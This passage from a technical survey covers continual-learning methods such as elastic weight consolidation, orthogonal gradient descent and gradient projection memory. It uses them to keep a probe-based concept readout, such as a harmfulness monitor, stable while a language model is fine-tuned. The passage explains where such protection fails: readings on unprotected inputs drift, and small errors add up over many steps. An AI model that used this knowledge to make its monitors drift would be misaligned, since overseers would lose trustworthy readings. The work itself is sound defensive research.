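The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. The second contains all the information that the data from task A give about the weights, so anyone who had this term could train on B without keeping those data.

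Nobody can compute that term exactly for a real network, so EWC approximates it in two steps. The Laplace approximation replaces a complicated function near its peak with a quadratic one. At the trained weights the slope is zero, so what remains is the curvature:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid D_A)\approx\text{constant}+\tfrac12\,(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}F\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

This amounts to a Gaussian distribution centered on the old weights, narrow in the directions where the old data pin the weights down. For the curvature, EWC uses the Fisher information matrix,

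$$F_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_j}\right],$$

with inputs $x$ from the old data and labels $y$ drawn from the network's own predictions. It measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter those predictions. Near a minimum it matches the second derivative of the loss, but it requires only first derivatives, and it never makes the penalty negative.

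The diagonal approximation makes the Fisher matrix small enough to store. For a network with a million weights, the full matrix has a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the million on the diagonal, which are the importances $F_i$. The discarded entries describe how a change in one weight can offset a change in another.

### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on small images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of every image in one fixed, random way, so the tasks were equally hard but required different solutions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three of these tasks in turn. The network forgot the earlier tasks under plain training. It forgot less with an equal penalty on every weight, but could not learn the second task properly. With EWC it learned the new tasks and retained the earlier ones, and its error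 rate grew only modestly over a longer sequence of tasks.

They also compared which weights different tasks relied on. When two tasks differed only in the shuffling of a small square at the center of the image, both relied on similar weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, the tasks used different weights near the input but still shared those near the output, where the labels were the same.

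Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC forgets less than plain training or applying the same penalty to every weight, but learns later tasks slightly less well. They did not match the original accuracy. On ten tasks made by shuffling the pixels of digit images, EWC did clearly better only on the first, since plain training forgot little on average. EWC's advantage extended to more tasks when the digits were rotated instead.

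The harder test in the original work used Atari games. Each run drew ten games from 19 on which a standard game-playing network reaches human level. One network played them in long blocks, in random order, and returned to each game several times. Each game's score ranged from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Under ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, the network learned several games but still scored less in total than ten separate networks.

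This test combined EWC with other measures. The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one, and each layer had some settings specific to each game. It also had a separate store of recent play for each game and a module that identified the current game. The penalty for a game began only after 20 million frames of play, which gave the network time to learn before the penalty limited changes to its weights.

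Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the importance estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise that mostly avoided the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher information was a useful guide. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, did as much damage as the noise that mostly avoided important weights. A low importance estimate is therefore weak evidence that a weight can change safely.

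### Two other measures of importance

EWC computes importance at the end of a task. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, instead add it up during training. At each step they multiply a weight's change by the slope of the loss, which gives that weight's contribution to the fall in the loss. The importance is

$$\Omega_k=\frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2+\xi},$$

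where $\omega_k$ is the weight's total contribution, $\Delta_k$ is how far it moved over the task and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the two-weight unit starts at (0,0) and learns to output 2 on p = (1,1). Both weights move from 0 to 1, and the loss ½(w·p − 2)² falls from 2 to 0. Each weight gets credit for half of the fall, so both importances are about 1.

On ten shuffled-digit tasks, synaptic intelligence performed about as well as the published EWC results and only slightly worse than a network trained on all the tasks at once. It is a poor fit for a representation that already exists when protection begins, as in a pretrained network. If the unit's weights start at (1,1), further training on p doesn't move them, so the method assigns both zero importance, however much the old reading depends on them.

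Memory aware synapses, by Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, ignores the loss and measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight. For speed it uses the squared length of the output vector $f(x)$:

$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x_n)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

This needs no labels and works on any trained network with any inputs. Aljundi and colleagues took an image classifier that had learned to identify flowers and trained it to identify birds.

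| Method | Loss of accuracy on flowers (points) | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.2 | 53.8% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 2.9 | 51.2% |
| EWC | 1.6 | 50.7% |
| Memory aware synapses | 0.7 | 50.4% |

The network learned less about birds with the methods that caused less forgetting. But when the second task was recognizing indoor scenes, all three penalties cut forgetting to 1.5 points or less, and the network learned the scenes as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. How much a penalty limits new learning therefore depends on how much the new task needs to change the weights that the old task uses.

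### Aiming the penalty at one representation

All three methods, as usually applied, protect everything the network learned on a task. A monitor only requires its own reading to stay put, and the same mathematics can protect just that. Let $c(x)$ be the concept readout, for instance the dot product of a probe vector with the activations after layer 20. If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the reading changes by about $g(x)\cdot\delta$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of $c(x)$ with respect to the weights. The average squared change over the probe inputs is then

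$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)\cdot\delta)^2\big]=\delta^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,g(x)^{\top}\big]\,\delta,$$

and keeping only the diagonal gives

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial c(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) derives this kind of penalty for preserving any smooth quantity. The usual EWC formula is the special case in which that quantity is the loss on each old example. The concept version also fits the Bayesian argument, because it is the Fisher information of a model that predicts $c(x)$ with Gaussian noise of variance 1.

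A weight that is not upstream of the concept cannot affect $c(x)$, so its $F_i$ is exactly zero. If the concept is read out after layer 20 of a 32-layer model, the penalty does not restrict layers 21 to 32, and it restricts weights in layers 1 to 20 only to the extent that $c(x)$ is sensitive to them. If the designated representation is a whole vector, $F_i$ uses the sum of the squared derivatives of its entries.

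A probe's raw score is a better choice of $c$ than the probability computed from it, because the probability barely responds to small changes when the probe is very confident. The squared-length shortcut is also a bad idea for a single readout. The derivative of $c^2$ is $2c$ times the derivative of $c$, so inputs with a score near zero would hardly count, and those are the borderline cases for a monitor with its threshold at zero.

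Protecting only a narrow target can leave a network much more able to learn new tasks. Aljundi and colleagues trained a network on eight image tasks in turn, beginning with flowers, and computed the importance of each weight from a single species, the Krishna Kamal. After all eight tasks, accuracy had dropped by 2% on that species and by 8% on the flower set as a whole. Accuracy on the last task reached 84%, compared with 69% when the penalty protected everything. Here the penalty protected the output for one class rather than an internal activation, but the calculation is the same.

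As with freezing, the later layers can still stop using the concept, so preserving a safety behavior would require a second penalty term for the output that depends on the concept.

### The two-weight unit under EWC

In the two-weight unit, the readout is the unit's value on p = (1,1), so its gradient is (1,1) and F = (1,1). The new task requires 3 on q = (1,0), and training minimizes

$$\tfrac12(w\cdot q-3)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big[(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-1)^2\big].$$

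The second weight does not move. The first moves by 2/(1 + λ), where the gradients of the new task's loss and the penalty cancel.

| λ | Final weights | Output on q (target 3) | Reading on p (originally 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | (1.2, 1) | 1.2 | 2.2 |

No value of λ gives both a good output on q and an unchanged reading on p. This looks like the familiar conflict between stability and plasticity, but here the conflict is artificial. The weights (3,−1) give 3 on q and still 2 on p, so a change of (2,−2) satisfies both demands. The full Fisher matrix would allow it:

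$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \delta^{\top}F\delta=(\delta_1+\delta_2)^2,$$

which is zero for δ = (2,−2). With this penalty, training ends at (3,−1) for any positive λ. The entire compromise comes from the diagonal approximation, which charges for each weight's movement separately and so cannot recognize that the two changes cancel.

However, the full matrix protects only the probe inputs. With weights (3,−1), the unit's value on (0,1) has changed from 1 to −1. Adding (0,1) as a second probe input would prevent this change, but it would also hold both weights in place, so the unit could not learn the task.

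In a real network, too, the diagonal can miss almost all of the Fisher matrix. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator small enough for them to compute its full Fisher matrix. The diagonal version's error was about as large as the matrix itself, making it about as inaccurate as replacing the matrix with zeros. They found that the gradients for different examples point in nearly the same direction $u$ when the generator works on very noisy images. The matrix is then close to $\alpha uu^{\top}$ for some number $\alpha$, and the penalty becomes a multiple of $(u\cdot\delta)^2$. This penalty needs no more storage than the diagonal one, because $u$ also has one entry per weight. Combined with replay of generated images, it more than halved forgetting on a large image dataset compared with replay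 alone or replay with diagonal EWC.

The unit's Fisher matrix has exactly this form, with u = (1,1). For a concept readout, one could likewise store the gradient $g(x)$ for each probe input and penalize the average of $(g(x)\cdot\delta)^2$ without building the matrix. Each gradient has one entry per upstream weight, so storing them would take little memory for a few probe inputs but a lot for thousands. If the gradients are nearly parallel, as in the image generator, a few would be enough.

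### Computing the Fisher information

The original paper did not specify how to compute the Fisher information, and researchers have since computed it in several ways. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), van de Ven compared five of these methods on a classifier that learned ten kinds of small pictures, two kinds at a time.

| Labels and examples used | Final accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
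|---|---|---|
| Every possible label, all examples | 84.9% | 972 |
| Every possible label, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| One label drawn from the network's predictions, all examples | 83.8% | 817 |
| Correct label only, all examples | 83.3% | 817 |
| Correct label only, batches of 128 | 83.4% | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 |

The gaps between the versions are small next to the gain from using EWC, and with standard errors of around 0.7 points, some may be due to chance. The best value of λ varied far more between versions, by orders of magnitude on an easier digit test, so a λ copied from another paper can be badly wrong. The batched version, which van de Ven thinks is probably the most common, adds up the gradients of a batch before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. He recommends doing the exact calculation on fewer examples.

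The exact calculation is easy for a concept readout because there are no labels to average over, and a few hundred probe inputs require only a few hundred gradients. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reduces the computation further by reusing the running record of squared gradients that common training algorithms already keep. In EWC, this record did slightly better than the Fisher information on three tests. But it describes the training loss, so it cannot single out one concept.

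A larger problem comes from using only the correct labels. For a classifier's final layer, the importance of a weight is proportional to the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. An example that the network gets right with 99% confidence therefore counts 1/1,600 as much as one it gets right with 60% confidence. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that EWC often does poorly because it underrates the weights behind the network's most confident answers. They propose flipping the sign of all the class scores while computing importance, so that a confident right answer produces a large gradient. They also find that memory aware synapses overrates some weights, because it protects those that give a class a very negative score, even though moderate changes in such a score hardly affect the prediction.

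In the two-weight unit, the loss ½(w·p − 2)² has zero gradient once the unit outputs exactly 2 on p, so importances based on the correct answer are (0,0) and EWC protects nothing. Wiest traces the problem to the size of each example's loss gradient and divides it out. If the unit outputs 1.9, its squared loss gradients are (0.01, 0.01). Dividing by the squared error, 0.01, gives (1,1), the same as the concept-specific importances. (At exactly 2 the ratio is 0/0, and Wiest's method ignores the example.) The correction raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, by 2.0 points over ordinary EWC, and Wiest's variants also did better than flipping the scores. It also keeps mislabeled examples, which have large losses, from dominating the importances. The concept-specific version avoids both problems because it uses the gradient of the reading itself, which doesn't depend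 on a correct answer.

### When the network changes a lot

The quadratic penalty describes the network accurately only near the old weights. Consider two weights in sequence, $a$ and $b$, so that the reading on the input 1 is their product. At the start $a=b=1$, the reading is 1 and its gradient is (1,1). The full Fisher matrix considers a change of $(t,-t)$ free. The true reading after that change is

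$$(1+t)(1-t)=1-t^2,$$

which is 0.99 for t = 0.1 but 0 for t = 1. A small step along this direction is safe and a large one destroys the concept, at no cost in the penalty.

The penalty also applies to harmless changes. Setting a = 2 and b = ½ leaves the reading unchanged on every input, but the diagonal penalty is 0.625λ. Raising a to 1.5 without changing b increases the reading by half, but the penalty is only 0.125λ. Swapping two units in a layer below the concept, along with their connections, is also harmless but can incur a large penalty. Because so many weight settings are equivalent, EWC heavily penalizes many good ones that are far from the original weights.

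Even where the quadratic is accurate, a penalty limits drift without preventing it. In the two-weight unit, suppose the new task requires 21 on q instead of 3. At λ = 9, the first weight then moves by 20/10 = 2 and the reading on p rises to 4, as it did with no penalty when the task required 3. A λ chosen during modest fine-tuning can therefore be far too weak for training that requires much larger changes. Raising λ enough can keep the reading stable, but the network then learns the new task less well.

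If EWC keeps a penalty for every old task, the network becomes steadily harder to change over a long sequence of tasks. With λ = 1 and nine old tasks that each contribute an importance of 1, the first weight moves only a tenth of the distance the new task requires. *NORACL* (2026) derives the general pattern for a simple linear network of fixed size, where the share of each new task that the network can store shrinks as a power of the number of tasks. Someone protecting a single concept can avoid this by keeping only that concept's penalty, but the penalty should stay centered on the original weights. If it is recentered on the latest weights after each round of training on q, with λ = 9, the reading rises from 2 to 2.2, then 2.38, then 2.54, and eventually approaches 4.

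In measurements of real representations, too, the effect of EWC depends on the strength of its penalty. Ramasesh and colleagues found that as they raised the penalty on an image classifier, the layers near the output changed less while it learned a second task. A 2026 comparison described later found that strong EWC nearly froze a network's representations. However, Ramasesh and colleagues measured similarity with CKA, which ignores rotations, so their result does not establish that a readout trained before the second task would have kept working.

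### EWC in larger models

EWC remains a standard baseline, including in work on large models, but it has to store an old value and an importance for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that means another 16 billion numbers. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) reduces this storage by training only a small adapter, made of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to the original weights. Penalizing changes to $A$ and $B$ separately causes the same problem as with the two weights in sequence, since only their product affects the network. The method therefore measures importance for the product, and it trains one shared adapter on all the tasks. AlignGuard-LoRA, which comes up again in connection with refusals, also uses Fisher information to restrict an adapter.

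Some papers use the Fisher information without the penalty. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to choose training documents, by checking whether each document's gradient falls mainly along directions to which the pretrained model is sensitive or along directions in which the model has room to learn.

A test on brain scans suggests that the standard penalty, EWC, can be unreliable when the data change a lot. In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) trained models with 33 million to 676 million weights to reconstruct scans, first of healthy aging, then neurodegenerative disease, then developmental and psychiatric conditions, and finally tumors. They measured how accurately the models still reproduced earlier kinds of scan, voxel by voxel, in decibels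 (higher is better). After the tumor scans, the model trained with EWC scored 10.1, 8.3 and 13.2 on the three earlier groups, while a method that fully protects selected modules scored 25.6, 18.5 and 19.3. EWC's peak forgetting was 10.2 decibels, worse than the 5.9 for plain sequential training, which has no protection.

The ranking reversed on structural similarity, where EWC averaged 0.835, plain training 0.829 and module protection 0.810. Structural similarity was also the models' training loss. If the importances came from that loss, as they usually do in EWC, they would have protected structure but let the voxel intensities drift. If a readout depends on something the loss does not measure, that could also drift, which is a strong reason to compute the importances from the readout itself.

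## Removing the updates that would disturb the representation

Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would change the representation before applying the update to the weights. A penalty only discourages such changes, so a strong enough gradient from the new task can outweigh it. In the two-weight unit, the reading on p = (1,1) has the gradient (1,1), so it changes only if the sum of the weights changes. The new task, which requires 3 on q = (1,0), starts with the gradient (−2,0). The component of this gradient along (1,1) is (−1,−1), and subtracting it leaves (−1,1). Because training moves against the gradient, the first weight rises as fast as the second falls. Training stops after a total change of (2,−2), at the weights (3,−1), the same weights that the full Fisher penalty produced. The unit then gives 3 on q and still gives 2 on p.

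But as with the full Fisher penalty, the reading on the unprotected input (0,1) falls from 1 to −1. Projection kept the reading on p fixed by changing the second weight, which alone determines the reading on (0,1). Ordinary training, which ends at (3,1), would have left that reading at 1.

If we also protect (0,1), every update must be at right angles to both (1,1) and (0,1), and in two dimensions only a zero update satisfies both conditions. The value on q then stays at 2 − 1 = 1, because q equals p minus (0,1) and the readings on both are fixed. In any network, projection likewise protects only what the probe inputs cover, and new learning cannot use the directions it protects.

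### Orthogonal gradient descent

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm for deep networks, called OGD. The algorithm starts after the network has learned its first task.

1. For a sample of old examples, compute the gradient of the protected output with respect to all the weights.
2. Subtract from each of these gradients its components along the vectors already in storage, and store what remains. The stored vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are then all at right angles to one another.
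3. For each batch of the new task, compute the ordinary gradient $g$ and replace it with
$$\tilde g=g-\sum_i\frac{g\cdot v_i}{v_i\cdot v_i}\,v_i .$$
4. Take the usual step, $w\leftarrow w-\eta\tilde g$.
5. When the new task is finished, add its gradients to the store in the same way.

Since $\tilde g\cdot g=\lVert\tilde g\rVert^2$, a small enough step against the projected gradient $\tilde g$ still reduces the new task's loss unless $\tilde g$ is zero, in which case the network can't learn anything from that batch.

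For a classifier, Farajtabar and colleagues protect the score of the correct class. They use the gradient of this score rather than of the loss, which avoids EWC's problem of underrating the weights behind confident answers.

To protect a single concept, we store one gradient per probe input, the gradient ∇c(x) of the concept readout. As with the concept-specific penalty, weights that are not upstream of the concept train as usual. Protecting a designated representation with 4,096 entries would require 4,096 gradients per probe input. Even a single readout takes a lot of memory in a large model. Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 5 billion weights upstream of layer 20's output, so gradients for 200 probe inputs would contain about a trillion numbers, over a hundred times as many as the model has weights.

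The projection also has to be the last operation on the update. Adam, a common training algorithm for language models, rescales each weight's step separately. If it halved the second weight's step in the two-weight unit, the permitted step (1,−1) would become (1,−½), and the reading on p would rise. Farajtabar and colleagues used plain gradient descent and left Adam to future work. A simple fix is to project the full update after the training algorithm has computed it, as Min, Wright and colleagues (2023) do in *SketchOGD*.

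The original tests used images of handwritten digits and a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The network learned five tasks in a row, and OGD stored 200 gradients per task. The table shows the network's accuracy on the first task after it had learned all five.

| Method | Shuffled pixels | Rotated digits | Two digits per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | 79.5% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 72.6% | 92.9% |
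| EWC | 64.5% | 61.9% | 90.2% |
| Plain training | 60.6% | 62.9% | 88.2% |
| Training on all data so far | 93.2% | 92.1% | 99.6% |

A-GEM uses a looser projection that keeps old examples and changes an update only if it would increase the average loss on them. OGD performed about as well without keeping any old data. It also interfered little with new learning, since OGD and plain training both reached 92.4% accuracy on the last of the shuffled tasks. None of the methods performed well when the tasks were very different, such as when digits were rotated by more than 90 degrees.

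### Why small errors add up

In the two-weight unit the protection is exact, because the reading is a linear function of the weights. In a deep network it is not. If the weights change by δ, the reading becomes

$$c(w+\delta)=c(w)+\nabla c\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Projection makes the middle term zero. It does nothing about the next one, which is why the guarantee is only first-order. For a single small step this hardly matters, since a step a tenth as long leaves a hundredth of the error.

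But training takes thousands of steps, and OGD keeps using the gradients it stored at the old weights $w^*$. Every step is at right angles to those gradients, so the total change Δ is too. The reading therefore moves by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, which grows with the square of the total distance traveled. Smaller steps don't help if the weights end up just as far away. Farajtabar and colleagues found that OGD did worse at high learning rates. This is consistent with the quadratic growth, because they trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, and a higher rate generally moves the weights further in that time.

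Recomputing the gradients during training makes the error much smaller. In the last section's example of two weights in sequence, the reading is the product $ab$, and both weights start at 1. An update orthogonal to the stored gradient (1,1) can raise $a$ to 2 while lowering $b$ to 0, which takes the reading from 1 to 0. The up-to-date gradient is $(b,a)$, so updates orthogonal to it are proportional to $(a,-b)$. If $a$ rises by 10% in a step, $b$ falls by 10%, and the reading is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After seven such steps, $a$ has nearly doubled and the reading is still 0.93. With steps of 1%, doubling $a$ takes 70 steps and leaves the reading at 0.993. When the gradients are recomputed at each step, the error over a given distance is proportional to the step size.

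Results with real networks agree. In *ONG*, Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025) trained a network on 15 shuffled-digit tasks. At the end, accuracy on the first task was 38.9% with OGD and 74.7% with OGD+, a variant that keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients after each task. On 15 rotated-digit tasks, first-task accuracy was 41.8% with OGD and 69.7% with OGD+.

Researchers on continual learning usually assume that the old data are gone, but someone protecting a monitor can easily keep a few hundred probe inputs. Refreshing the gradients then takes one backward pass per probe input. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) refreshes its protected directions at regular intervals in this way, although it protects a language model's general abilities from safety training rather than the reverse.

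*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that first-order protection gives false reassurance about safety behavior. In its analysis, the fine-tuning gradient starts out nearly at right angles to the few weight directions that matter most for safety, but as the weights move, the curvature of the new task's loss turns the gradient toward those directions. The weights' movement along them grows with the square of the training time, and the damage to safety grows with the fourth power of that time.

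However, the theorem describes ordinary gradient descent. If every step is projected, this movement cannot occur as long as the sensitive directions stay the same. Projection with old gradients still fails when those directions rotate, and Springer and colleagues rightly note that a projection would have to track them. Their experiments fine-tuned models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights on seven datasets but did not test any projection method, so the results don't show how quickly a regularly refreshed projection would fail.

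### Protecting the inputs of every layer

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, avoid the first-order limit by protecting something stricter than the final output. Their method, GPM, starts from a single linear layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If training changes the matrix by ΔW, the output on an old input becomes

$$(W+\Delta W)x=Wx+\Delta W\,x,$$

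so the output stays the same exactly when ΔW x = 0. This holds however large ΔW is. If ΔW sends several old inputs to zero, it also sends every combination of them to zero.

GPM makes use of the form of a linear layer's gradient. For one example it is $e\,x^{\top}$, where $e$ is the error arriving from the layer above, so each row of the gradient is a multiple of the input. To protect old inputs, it is enough to remove their directions from the rows:

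$$G\leftarrow G-G\,M M^{\top},$$

where $G$ is the layer's gradient and the columns of $M$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the old inputs.

To find $M$, GPM runs 100 to 300 old examples through the network after each task and records each layer's inputs. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which these inputs are largest. GPM keeps the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of the inputs' total squared length, usually 95% or more. After the next task, it removes the part of the new inputs that the stored directions already cover and adds directions for the rest.

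Suppose we use this to protect the representation after layer 20 of a 32-layer language model. The first layer's inputs come directly from the fixed encoding of the tokens. If its weight updates send those inputs to zero, its outputs stay the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before. The same argument applies to each layer up to layer 20. But if we leave one of these layers unprotected, the layers above it receive inputs that their projections were not built for, and the guarantee no longer holds. Exact protection must therefore cover every weight matrix up to the representation, including those in the attention mechanism, for every token of every probe input. The token encoding and the scaling factors between layers must also stay frozen. (Saha, Garg and Roy likewise trained the scaling factors in their networks only on the first task.) Layers 21 to 32 can still train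 without these restrictions.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) states the same condition for language models from which a developer wants to delete selected knowledge. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) uses a similar method, which records a model's activations on reasoning problems and permits only weight changes that map those activations to zero. The query, key and value matrices of a layer all receive the same input, so one calculation works for all three.

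GPM guarantees more than OGD because it restricts the updates more. For the two weights in sequence, OGD with fresh gradients lets $a$ rise while $b$ falls. GPM protects the input to each weight separately, and because each input is a single number, this freezes both weights. In general, GPM preserves all the intermediate activations on the probe inputs, even though a monitor needs only one number computed from them.

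In practice GPM isn't exact either, because it drops the smallest directions regardless of their importance for any particular concept. If a readout depends on a small component of a layer's input, that component could be among the few percent that GPM discards. OGD's gradients don't have this weakness, since they come from the readout itself.

### GPM's results and memory use

Saha, Garg and Roy compared average accuracy over all tasks on four image benchmarks: ten shuffled-digit tasks, ten groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, twenty groups of five classes from miniImageNet, and five separate datasets.

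| Method | Shuffled digits | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 93.9% | 72.5% | 60.4% | 91.2% |
| EWC | 90.0% | 68.8% | 52.0% | 88.6% |
| Replay | 87.2% | 71.7% | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| OGD | 82.6% | – | – | – |
| All tasks at once | 96.7% | 79.6% | 69.5% | 91.5% |

On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, GPM's average forgetting rounded to zero. It still scored 7 to 9 points below a network trained on all the tasks at once, so most of the gap came from learning new tasks less well. When the network learned the ten digits one at a time and had to choose among all of them, GPM scored 70.7%, compared with 81.8% for a method that replays generated images of old digits.

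EWC beat OGD by 7 points here, although OGD was well ahead in the OGD paper's tests. The two comparisons used different settings and numbers of tasks, so neither shows which method is better.

On the shuffled digits, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD and trained in 245 seconds, compared with OGD's 1,658. It needs less memory because each direction it stores has only as many entries as one layer's input, while each gradient OGD stores has an entry for every weight. The memory saving would be similar in a large language model. For Llama-3.1-8B up to layer 20, even a complete set of directions for every weight matrix would take about 5 billion numbers, roughly as many as the weights it protects. OGD would need about a trillion numbers for 200 probe inputs.

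### How quickly the free directions run out

GPM's restrictions accumulate with each task. In Saha, Garg and Roy's experiments, the second layer of the digit network had 100 possible input directions. Over the first six tasks, the number GPM had reserved rose from 60 to 82, 93, 97, 99 and finally 100, after which that layer could not change at all. The network continued to learn because its first layer still had 241 of its 784 directions free after the tenth task. On the five separate datasets, GPM had reserved 78% of the whole space by the end. Saha, Garg and Roy point out that dissimilar tasks fill the space faster and that no new learning is possible once it is full.

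*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. When the network learned the digits two at a time, OGD kept 99.9% accuracy on the first pair but reached only 42.7% on the last, compared with 91.0% for plain training. In a similar test by Farajtabar and colleagues, OGD scored 99.2% on the last pair, but their network had separate outputs for each pair.

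Protecting a single concept adds its directions only once, so the free space does not keep shrinking, but that one addition can use up much of it. With 200 prompts of 50 tokens each, a typical weight matrix in Llama-3.1-8B would receive 10,000 protected inputs, each with 4,096 entries. Unless those inputs span fewer than 4,096 dimensions, exact protection would freeze the matrix completely. GPM's threshold leaves some directions free by making the protection approximate. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026), which uses a similar projection in models that handle images and text, limits the number of protected directions so that at least one always stays free.

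A smaller set of probe inputs leaves more room for learning but protects less. Exact GPM protects an input if its activations lie within the protected span at every layer. OGD protects it to first order if its gradient is a linear combination of the stored gradients. In the two-weight unit, protecting p also protects (2,2) but not (0,1). A monitor for harmful requests could therefore keep exactly the same readings on a thousand known requests while its readings on a new kind change. Projection can make such a change larger than ordinary training would, as it did for (0,1), because it confines all the learning to directions that the probe inputs don't use.

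### When old and new inputs overlap

Projection works best when the new task's inputs have little in common with the protected ones. In their review, Hess and colleagues write that these methods perform poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. If a new input lies entirely within a layer's protected span, its projected gradient is zero, and the layer can't learn from that input.

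Near-overlap can be worse than complete overlap. Suppose the new task in the two-weight unit uses the input (1, 0.9) instead of q, and requires the unit's value to rise by 2, from 1.9 to 3.9. To preserve the reading on p, the second weight must fall by as much as the first one rises, so changing each weight by $t$ raises the value on the new input by only $t-0.9t=0.1t$. A rise of 2 therefore requires $t=20$, which gives the weights (21,−19). The reading on p is still 2, but the reading on (0,1) has gone from 1 to −19. In a deep network, such a large change would also make the first-order guarantee useless.

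The overlap matters only in the protected layers, because the layers above the representation train freely. But overlap is likely to be common for a concept such as harmfulness, because the probe inputs and most new training data are both ordinary sentences.

One response is to relax the projection. Hess and colleagues describe methods that scale down the gradient along protected directions instead of removing it, or that loosen the protection for the old tasks most related to the new one. A-GEM projects the new gradient only when it conflicts with the old task's gradient. Hess and colleagues tried combining this approach with replay, hoping to prevent the temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks at the start of each new task, but found no clear and consistent benefit.

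Rules like A-GEM's require a loss that should not increase. A fixed readout has no such loss, because its value should not move in either direction. One could use the probe's classification loss instead, but the scores of harmful requests could then rise and those of harmless ones could fall. This would be acceptable for a monitor that only raises an alarm above a threshold, but not where something depends on the exact value.

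### Cheaper and more selective projections

Much of the later work tries to reduce OGD's memory use. *SLE-FNO* (2026), which trains networks for physical simulation, found that exact OGD ran out of GPU memory and made training "overly stiff". Compressing the stored gradients solved both problems. Min and colleagues compress gradients as they arrive. Their simplest version keeps a table with a fixed number of columns and adds each new gradient to every column, multiplied by a different random number each time. The columns then approximately span the most important gradients. With the same amount of memory, this tended to outperform other compressed forms of OGD. For language models, *Beyond Retention* (2026) estimates the protected directions only within the weights of an adapter, which has far fewer weights than the full model.

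Singh and colleagues' method projects only some updates. For each layer, it compares the new gradient with a random sample of stored ones and finds the highest cosine similarity. It applies the update unchanged if that similarity is above an upper threshold, discards it if the similarity is below a lower threshold, and projects it otherwise. On five shuffled-digit tasks, the method used 155 megabytes, compared with 7,278 for OGD.

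| Benchmark | OGD, average accuracy | Selective projection, range over four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits, five tasks | 79.3% | 76.1–78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.0% | 61.5–65.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.6% | 13.7–15.1% |

On the shuffled digits, the method saved a lot of memory with a small loss of accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 it used slightly more memory than OGD. It would also be risky for a fixed readout, because it lets an update through unprojected if the update closely matches a stored gradient. Singh and colleagues store gradients of old losses, so such an update reduces the old loss as well as the new one. If the stored gradients were those of a concept reading, such an update would change the reading a lot. Even for losses, the rule checks only the best match, so the update could still conflict with another stored gradient.

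Other researchers combine projection with the natural gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix so that training takes longer steps in directions that hardly affect the predictions. Yadav and colleagues found that a simple combination of the two was less accurate than ordinary OGD. On the 15 shuffled-digit tasks, its average accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 82.7% for OGD. On rotated digits, the scores were 69.1% and 77.7%.

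One possible cause is that the algorithm multiplies the stored gradients by the inverse Fisher matrix too, and then makes updates perpendicular to the results. Suppose the multiplication halves the second entry in the two-weight unit. The stored gradient (1,1) becomes (1,½). The step (1,−2) is perpendicular to (1,½), so the algorithm permits it, but it lowers the reading on p by 1.

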